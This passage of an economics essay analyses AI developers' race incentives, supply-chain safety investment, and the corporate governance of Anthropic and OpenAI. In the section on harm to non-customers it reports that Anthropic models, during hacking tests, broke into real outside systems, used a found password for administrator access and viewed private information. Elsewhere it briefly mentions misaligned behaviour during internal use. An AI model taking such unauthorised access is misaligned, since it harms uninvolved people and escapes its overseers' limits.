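| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 8%, each firm is worth 10 if both pace and 7.7 if both race. If only one races, it is worth 12.5 and its rival 4.3. If the firms had to choose once and for all, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. Pacing can survive in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm sees the other's capability immediately and races if it falls behind. A firm that starts racing therefore never builds up a lead. Its rival races too, so it gets 7.7 instead of 10.

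With these numbers, the boundaries between the three regions in the last column are at hazards of 5% and 10%. Below 5% the firms race, and threats don't prevent it. Fudenberg and Koh show that even if each firm threatened to race forever after any breach, permanent joint pacing would be stable only if it was worth at least as much as joint racing.

When the hazard exceeds 10%, only pacing is an equilibrium of the two strategies. A firm on the threshold with a small lead over a rival that always races can slow to the pace of safety. It then gives up profit growth of 10% a year but avoids a hazard of more than 10% for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing down is the better choice for the firm, so a threat to race regardless isn't credible.

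Between 5% and 10%, both strategies are equilibria, and a firm cannot reach the better outcome alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a slight lead is worth 0.345 times its current profit rate if it races. If the leader slows down and its rival races past the point where they are level, the leader is worth 0.340. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the model's formulas give about 0.370. The leader should slow down only if it is fairly confident that its rival will do the same.

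### How much danger the firms would accept

With a cutoff of 5% a year, two firms would still prefer racing to pacing at a hazard of 4.9%, even though ten years of racing would then carry a 39% chance of disaster. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Spread evenly over ten years of racing, that is a hazard of about 1% to 3% a year, so firms that believed his estimate and cared only about profit would race.

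The cutoff also depends on how fast racing makes profits grow, and 10% a year is slow for this industry. The combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled between January and August 2026. If joint racing doubled each firm's profits every year, the same formula with g = 0.5 would put the cutoff at about 35% a year. Profits can't keep doubling, and the model's valuations fail if profits grow faster than the discount rate forever. But during a boom, a company that slows down gives up far more than the example assumes.

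The firms' calculation leaves out outsiders' losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of these losses into account. Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders ten times what the two firms are worth, the same ratio as in the earlier example, where the prize was 100 and the loss 1,000. A planner who counted that loss would want the firms to pace at any hazard above about 0.45% a year, an eleventh of the firms' cutoff. Counting customers' gains from faster progress would raise the planner's cutoff. But at any hazard between the two cutoffs, profit-seeking firms would race even if they trusted each other completely.

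Whether firms pause also depends on how far safety has already fallen behind. Suppose the firms in the table are level but have already passed the threshold. At a hazard of 8%, they will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years; otherwise, they will race even under the pacing strategy. At 12%, they will wait up to about 3.9 years. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. If safety is already years behind, self-interest may no longer be enough to bring the firms back to a safe pace.

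The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, if a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, both firms can do better by taking turns advancing beyond the threshold than by pacing steadily. Each lets the other profit from its turn because it expects a turn of its own. By taking turns, they accept some risk of disaster that steady pacing would have avoided.

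### Faster safety, patience and secrecy

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive. It raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any danger, so firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research leads labs to speed up, because it makes every level of capability less dangerous and so leaves less reason to wait. Neither result settles how real developers would respond. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also make safety progress without spending anything on it, so the model cannot be used to test whether competition would lead them to spend too little.

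A lower discount rate also favours pacing, but only if the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold. Racing firms then face the greatest danger in later years, and patient firms give those years more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate affects neither cutoff. A developer that must impress investors before its next funding round may act like an impatient firm even if its founders are patient.

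Pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm can then race in secret and, by the time its rival notices, have a lead that the rival can never close as long as both keep racing.

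The length of the lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a short lag, and above the upper one, it can survive any lag. With the numbers in the table, the maximum lag that pacing can survive is about eight years at a hazard of 8%, two years at 6% and ten weeks at 5.1%. A lag of a few months would therefore matter only near the lower cutoff. If profit growth, discounting and danger all ran five times as fast, these maximums would be a fifth as long.

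The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until its release is doubtful. Anthropic's models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour during this internal use could cause damage. If models are also dangerous before release, secrecy could expose the other firm to a risk it cannot observe.

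Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models how the speed at which two firms can monitor each other's progress affects a race between them. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. They give the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example. Such a commitment would shorten or remove the lag before each firm sees the other's progress. It would not help below the lower cutoff, where firms would race even if they could see everything. In the version of the model with hidden progress, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at any lag.

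### Safety in the supply chain

The second loss, of customers, comes from ordinary product failures rather than shared catastrophes. Many business customers build their own products on a developer's model, so the pressure for safety passes through a supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a chain in which one provider supplies a model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

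The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for travellers. Safety training reduces the number of accidents, though each extra round helps less than the last. When accidents happen, only the agencies lose reputation or face fines.

An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals. The industry's total profit rises much less, because the rivals lose that business. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. If five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's accident costs raises its own profit 3.7 times as much as it raises the industry's.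 Business stealing was the main reason for haste in Gan's model, but in Tsoy's it gives agencies a reason to invest in safety.

Investment above the industry's optimum may still be too low for the public. Tsoy compares the agencies' investment with a broader standard that includes consumers' gains from the products. At this degree of similarity, investment exceeds that standard too when there are five agencies, but not when there are two. The standard leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and an appendix shows that including it can raise or lower the best level of investment. Extra competitors also reduce each agency's sales, so each has less reason to pay for safety training. Competition can therefore push investment above the industry's optimum while lowering what each agency invests.

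The provider's safety training helps all the agencies at once, but the provider gets only part of the benefit in each negotiation. Suppose it gets half, and the useful effect of its training data grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies also do some training of their own and pay a flat subscription, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. With the five agencies above and usage fees, which are Anthropic's main source of revenue, it does about an eighth, because the fees discourage the agencies from using the model.

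In that case the agencies make up the shortfall themselves. The chatbots end up just as safe, but every agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no training of their own and the provider does too little, the products are less safe. Either way, the agencies may be jointly willing to pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate one at a time, and none wants to pay for a benefit that its rivals also get.

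Tsoy's results apply only to harms from errors that become rarer as developers add training data, such as toxic replies and bad advice. They do not cover catastrophic risk. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it has no commercial reason to stop strangers from using the same underlying model to break into computers, and it could not stop them anyway.

### What business customers pay for

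Anthropic's leaders say the market rewards safety. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Dario Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told WIRED, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Dario Amodei also argues that a company's choice of customers shapes its incentives. Consumer companies that sell advertising gain from making their products addictive, he says, while business customers want much the same things as safety researchers.

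Some evidence supports the case that profit can hold developers back. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported their view. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third in 2025, against 25% for OpenAI. Figures the companies gave investors that summer also showed Anthropic slightly ahead in sales through the interfaces businesses use to build on their models, at $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

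Most of these sources have a stake in the answer. The Amodeis sell Claude, Salesforce is a business partner of Anthropic, and Menlo is an investor in it. OpenAI also disputes Menlo's figures. The sales figures are better evidence that Anthropic was doing well than that safety was the reason. Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better at their tasks, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for its work with spreadsheets and presentations.

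Customers also care about price, and they can leave. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By June, one technology company's chief executive had told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic's revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and an impressive new one from OpenAI. OpenAI's growth reportedly stalled later in the year after a disappointing release. Both explanations concerned the quality of the models, not their safety.

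Part of the disagreement comes from using "safety" to mean both reliability and the reduction of dangers that customers would never notice. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. That is reliability, which a customer can check in a few weeks of use. There is fairly good evidence that businesses pay for reliability, but much weaker evidence that they pay extra to reduce dangers they would never notice.

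Fortune (2026) raises another doubt in a commentary on Amodei's public warnings. It argues that by talking about safety so often, Amodei implies that the whole industry is unsafe. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds passengers of danger. This objection applies more to safety as a slogan than to safety as a product feature, since passengers who don't want to hear about crashes still want to avoid them.

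A developer can lose customers by setting limits meant to protect other people. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

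### Harm to people who are not customers

A buyer notices when a model invents a source or breaks a program, but may never learn that someone else used the same model to defraud a stranger. In a case Anthropic disclosed, the victims had no part in any sale. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and looked at a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A business that uses Claude to write software had no reason to buy less of it because of the incident, unless it feared the same could happen on its own network.

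In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that Anthropic's prospectus includes little about risks to anyone but investors, and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. This imbalance shows the limits of what investors can enforce, since they learn about harm to outsiders mainly when it threatens revenue or could lead to lawsuits. It doesn't prove that Anthropic neglects other people, because securities law requires a company to tell investors about threats to their money.

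Defenders of the market can reply that the same safeguards often protect both customers and the public. Kahn writes that many business customers value Claude because its guardrails are harder to get past, whether a user wants company secrets, hate speech or instructions for a biological weapon. A bank that pays for protection against leaks may therefore also help pay for protection against terrorists. This benefit is real but limited to safeguards that serve both purposes, and no bank needs its supplier to delay a more powerful model for six months while researchers study whether it might escape human control.

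The market therefore works best against faults that hurt the buyer and show up quickly, such as unreliable code, false answers and leaks of the buyer's data. It also works fairly well when a product harms the buyer's customers, who can complain and take their business elsewhere, as in Tsoy's travel agencies. It works less well when harm to the buyer is rare or hard to detect. Two models may seem equally good for years before a hidden flaw in one causes serious damage, and until then the developer that skipped extra testing has lower costs. Independent tests can help if buyers trust them and act on the results.

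Customers give developers little reason to prevent fraud, hacking and other harm to strangers, except where the safeguards customers want happen to protect strangers too. Beyond that, a developer's restraint has to come from its own values, fear of scandal, or the law, including liability that courts might impose.

A developer has a self-interested reason to avoid a catastrophe large enough to destroy it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it harms. Insurance often helps when the harm could exceed that amount, because an insurer that must pay for accidents charges careless clients more. According to Nolan, however, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole insurance industry. If so, no premium could fully reflect the danger, and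 the profits a developer stood to lose would still be too small to make it as careful as the public would want.

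## The case for restraint from inside the company

If customers and investors reward only part of the caution the public needs, the people who run the companies might supply the rest. A careful company near the front of the field might get its rivals to copy it. Founders might also write a company's legal rules so that it doesn't have to base every decision on profit.

### A leader that others follow

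Dario Amodei calls the first idea a "race to the top", a competition in which firms match one another's safety improvements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. The company would build carefully, publish its safety methods for others to use, and show by example that responsible practices are possible. Amodei says it would not rush to build safe AI before someone else built unsafe AI.

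Much of the pressure on other companies is supposed to come through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei says many joined because of one of its responsible practices. Whenever one of these candidates accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes add similar pressure.

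The example of two labs competing for a prize of 100 shows roughly how strong this pressure would have to be. In the first version of that game, a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. That figure could fall if recruits and customers favour the careful lab. Below about 58%, a lab with a careful rival does better to be careful too, because speed then earns it less than the 49 it gets from care. Below about 56%, care is better whatever the rival does. Care can therefore be the better choice even if the careful lab is still less likely to win, as long as its disadvantage is much smaller than before.

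It is unclear whether recruits have this much influence, because the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in telling recruits and customers that choosing Anthropic improves the whole industry. The influence can also run the other way, since candidates who turn Anthropic down for better pay or more computing power elsewhere give it a reason to match what they were offered.

Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to pull others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Gan's model suggests that the added risk could be large. In the model, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so a lab that entered to set a good example would have to improve the other two enough to offset that. Slowing down by itself would not be enough, since one lab's restraint achieved only about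 a quarter of what a common rule did.

Amodei's answer is that the technology would arrive even if Anthropic didn't build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build it either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, the fair comparison is with a race in which a less careful company has taken Anthropic's place. But if Anthropic's success attracted money and competitors that would otherwise have stayed away, its example also has to offset the effects of that added competition. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the best available test is whether other companies have adopted its practices.

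### What has spread, and why

The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which tied the training and release of stronger models to specified safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's record, credits the company with more or less inventing this type of policy and notes that other developers adopted versions of it. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

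The order of events fits Amodei's account, but it also fits other explanations. The nonprofit now called METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to several labs. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. California law now requires such documents from large developers. Anthropic's example probably influenced the content of other companies' policies, but governments gave those companies separate reasons to write them.

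Research methods have spread as well. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers showed how to split a small language model's internal activity into features that people could recognise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published larger-scale versions of the technique in 2024. An outside group had described much the same method a few weeks before Anthropic did, so here too the idea might have spread without Anthropic.

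More recently, Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September 2026 then called for similar steps across the industry. As with the safety policies, the government's involvement makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from Anthropic's example.

A competitor can copy a written policy or a published technique at little expense. None of these cases shows that a company can persuade a rival, by example alone, to accept something as expensive as a six-month delay. Publishing a cheap technique may still be worth a lot if it prevents a serious failure.

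In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reading of Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) doubts that a company's leaders should set the example at all. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei did not delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way.

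Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The dispute with the US military partly supports him, because the company kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons after the government began to punish it. The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but it gives less reason to expect that they would let themselves fall behind rivals, who would gain from every month of delay. Karpf's point about interest does not settle whether a rule is good, since one that suits Anthropic could also suit the public.

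### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A good example depends on the people who set it, and they may change their minds or leave. Founders who worry about this have tried to build restraint into their companies' legal structure.

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, so nobody owned a claim on its profits. Its 2018 charter made the unusual promise that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

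In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this was a promise of low enmity towards a safe rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and it can rewrite its own charter. The promise could in principle require OpenAI to stop competing altogether, but there is no public case of the company invoking it.

Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020, they present safety as their reason for building AI, and Amodei thought in January 2026 that AGI might be one or two years away. OpenAI has kept competing with it. If two labs each believe they are the more careful one, each will expect the other to stop, and a promise to stop competing and help will not end the race between them.

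### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI found that it could not raise enough money for computing as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit board's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that limit would go to the nonprofit.

A profit cap does little to change an investor's incentives until the company nears it. Beyond the cap, investors gain nothing from a bigger success but could still lose everything in a disaster, which gives them a reason to be cautious. OpenAI never came close to its cap, so it never gave up any profit because of it.

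OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, it removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned.

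Altman's dismissal is a poor test of whether a board can put safety before profit, although critics often take it as proof that investors and staff will defeat any safety-minded board. Employees did have a financial stake in the outcome, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. The directors also explained their decision badly, which made it easier for staff to side with Altman.

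The crisis shows the limits of a board's formal power to appoint and dismiss. The board had the legal right to act, but a developer is worth little without its researchers and computing power, and the company stood to lose both.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. Its investors had a direct interest in the change. SoftBank, which led an investment of up to $40 billion in 2025, reserved the right to cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

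The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI was incorporated and based, had the power to object. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company was removing its cap on profits because the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

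OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Investors and staff now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and it appoints and can replace the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation has a safety committee that can stop a model's release, but there is no well-known case of it doing so against the company's commercial interest. Nearly the same people sit on both boards.

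Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion before trial, and the restructuring went ahead. The attorneys general, who have no stake in a competing lab, got more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did by seeking an injunction.

The October 2025 agreement may not last. It was still in place in June 2026, when a critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify it if the company's structure made a share offering difficult. That would repeat what happened in 2019 and 2025, when OpenAI needed capital and loosened its restrictions.

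### Who appoints whom at Anthropic

Anthropic concedes that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance that interest against profit, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

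Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold a special share that lets them choose a majority of the board.

Before the share offering, holders of Anthropic's common stock elected two of its seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post based on the company's charter. Outside investors with voting preferred stock elected one director, and the trust elected the other four. The offering replaced this arrangement with five classes of stock, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

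| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
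| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, in a general vote. If a majority of the founders agree, they can decide all three seats. If they cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Outside investors have therefore lost the seat they used to fill. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any vote.

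The trustees elect their successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical expertise can ask for advice, but they may depend on the company to tell them when something is wrong.

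### What the trust can stop

Anthropic's trust cannot directly forbid the release of a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to replace four directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Using this power could in principle block anything from a product launch to a merger, but only if the trustees learn of the problem in time and find directors willing to act.

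They may have some more direct powers. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. Four days before the company filed its public prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Without access to those terms, outsiders cannot tell how much the trust can restrain the company.

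The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. Their delay suggests that they saw no urgent conflict with management, or that they were not acting as though they might soon need the majority.

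The trust is not publicly known to have ever overruled Anthropic's management for the sake of safety. This could mean that managers anticipate what the trustees would accept, that the two have agreed so far, or that the trust is weak. The public record is not enough to tell which.

The trust can also be overridden. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it, although Anthropic's structure is still better than OpenAI's, according to a paper that Fortune discussed. Mowshowitz concludes that under the structure in the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That protects it from Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, but gives it less protection from the people it is supposed to supervise.

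The founders' share has a different purpose, which is to protect the founders' judgement from investors. It can defeat a hostile takeover or a shareholder resolution that demands faster growth, and the sale of new stock cannot dilute it. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not quickly replace the directors they elect. These rules do not protect the public if the founders' judgement is bad, or if the founders come to want what investors want.

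### What the share offering changed

Alongside its $81 billion public offering in November 2026, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic kept about $117 billion after the banks bought extra shares and the company paid its fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an article written with a bot and based on the final prospectus.

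The sale left the trust's four seats unchanged and increased the founders' voting power, so on paper it made Anthropic more independent of investors. The company told buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported. The warning protects Anthropic if it sacrifices profit. Investors who bought the stock anyway may have approved of the mission or thought such a sacrifice unlikely.

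The offering also made the founders and many employees rich, and their wealth depends on the share price. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave about $4 billion. Anthropic has put about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the same price, into a fund for public benefit.

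These gifts reduce what the founders stand to gain personally but do not remove their interest in a high share price. A donor who plans to spend $16 billion on fighting disease can fund less of that work if the shares fall, and so may race as hard as someone who wants the money for personal use.

### Sharing the prize

The windfall clause, which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, is meant to address this problem by having developers commit money before anyone knows who will win. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits, usually defined as profits above a set share of the world's economic output. If the threshold were 1% of world output, the promise would take effect at a profit of more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever earned. Signing would cost a company little today because it will probably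 never have to pay, and if it does, it will be extraordinarily rich.

The clause works only by changing what the competitors want, since it does not block any decision about training or release. In the two-lab example, it would not do so if the leaders cared only about what they keep. If both labs promised to give 60% of the prize to the public, every payoff in the table would fall by 60%, and going fast would still be the better choice in every case.

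If the leaders value donated money as much as their own, whichever lab donates it, winning is worth the full 100 to a lab and losing is still worth 60. If its rival is careful, a lab expects 78.4 from being careful and 78.2 from going fast, so being careful is slightly better. With a donation above about 67%, being careful is better whatever the rival does. The clause therefore helps only if the share is large and each lab values its rival's donation nearly as much as its own.

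*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reached more hopeful results with a fuller model. In a wide range of cases, firms gained from joining the clause. They joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and seldom wanted to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. The model assumes that firms place some value on what the clause pays for.

A signed contract would be harder to abandon than a charter or a policy, because whoever was due to receive the money could sue. A company might still move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or persuade the recipients to accept less. No leading developer is known to have signed such a contract. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent, but OpenAI dropped it years before it could have cost investors anything.

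### Money, staff and computing power

A company's legal form doesn't remove the influence of people who have no votes but can withhold something it needs. Google, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, owned 13.4% of the company after the offering and has no general vote. But in April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion in new funding, $30 billion of which depended on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie that money to revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed down and missed such a target, it could lose funding when it needed it most.

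Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, owns some of its stock, and has offered to lend it money for the rent. Interest of 9% a year would be added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years, so a company that borrowed heavily this way would need much higher revenue later.

Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. A trust's power to appoint directors does not let it cancel these contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases alone in the October filing. About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion over a full year at that level, slightly less than the amount due.

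Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reasonably reply that, as Zinner points out, suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The offering also turned some conditional funding into cash. Google paid about $10 billion for new shares, so the financing Anthropic could still request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before it went public. With the proceeds of the sale, it could afford a delay, since it could meet more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate without earning anything.

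Employees could push a company toward restraint or away from it. OpenAI's employees forced the return of their chief executive in 2023, when their shares were about to become valuable. Anthropic's employees also hold shares, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust. But Amodei says many of them joined because of the company's safety practices. If he is right, they could threaten to leave if it dropped those practices, and the hiring market that is supposed to drive the race to the top would also protect Anthropic's own commitments. No developer has yet publicly faced a clear conflict between safety and the value of its employees' shares, so it is unknown how employees would act.

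Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, on the grounds that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. A few weeks later, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of that process. The two positions are consistent if the company thinks everyone should slow down but will not do so alone. Its founders have the votes to override their shareholders and the cash to survive a pause, so pressure from investors or creditors cannot fully explain this refusal. The founders say the reason is competition, which the company's legal form does not change.

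## The case for making developers pay for harm

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to be careful, whoever ran it. It would weigh its expected payments (the size of each possible harm times its probability) against its profits, and its choices would move closer to the planner's. Officials would not have to set its pace, which is useful when developers know more about their models than any government does.

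Much of the danger from AI now falls on people other than its developers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts judged that users and the public were most exposed to these risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them.

In the example of two labs competing for a prize of 100, a catastrophe cost outsiders 1,000. Suppose a court makes a fast lab pay the full 1,000 if its rival was careful, and splits the bill if both made the same choice. If its rival is careful, a lab can expect to gain 39 by being careful or lose 82 by going fast. If its rival is fast, it can expect to gain 17 by being careful or lose 87.5 by going fast. Both labs would do better by being careful, as long as they could pay the damages.

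### Five ways to charge for danger

| Policy | Who pays, and when | Who has to judge the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer, after harm, if it failed to take reasonable care | A court, afterwards |
| Strict liability | The developer, after harm, however careful it was | The developer, beforehand |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays premiums, and the insurer pays victims | The insurer, beforehand |
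| Tax on risky activity | The developer, whether or not harm follows | The government, beforehand |
| Safety subsidy | Taxpayers, whether or not harm follows | The government, beforehand |

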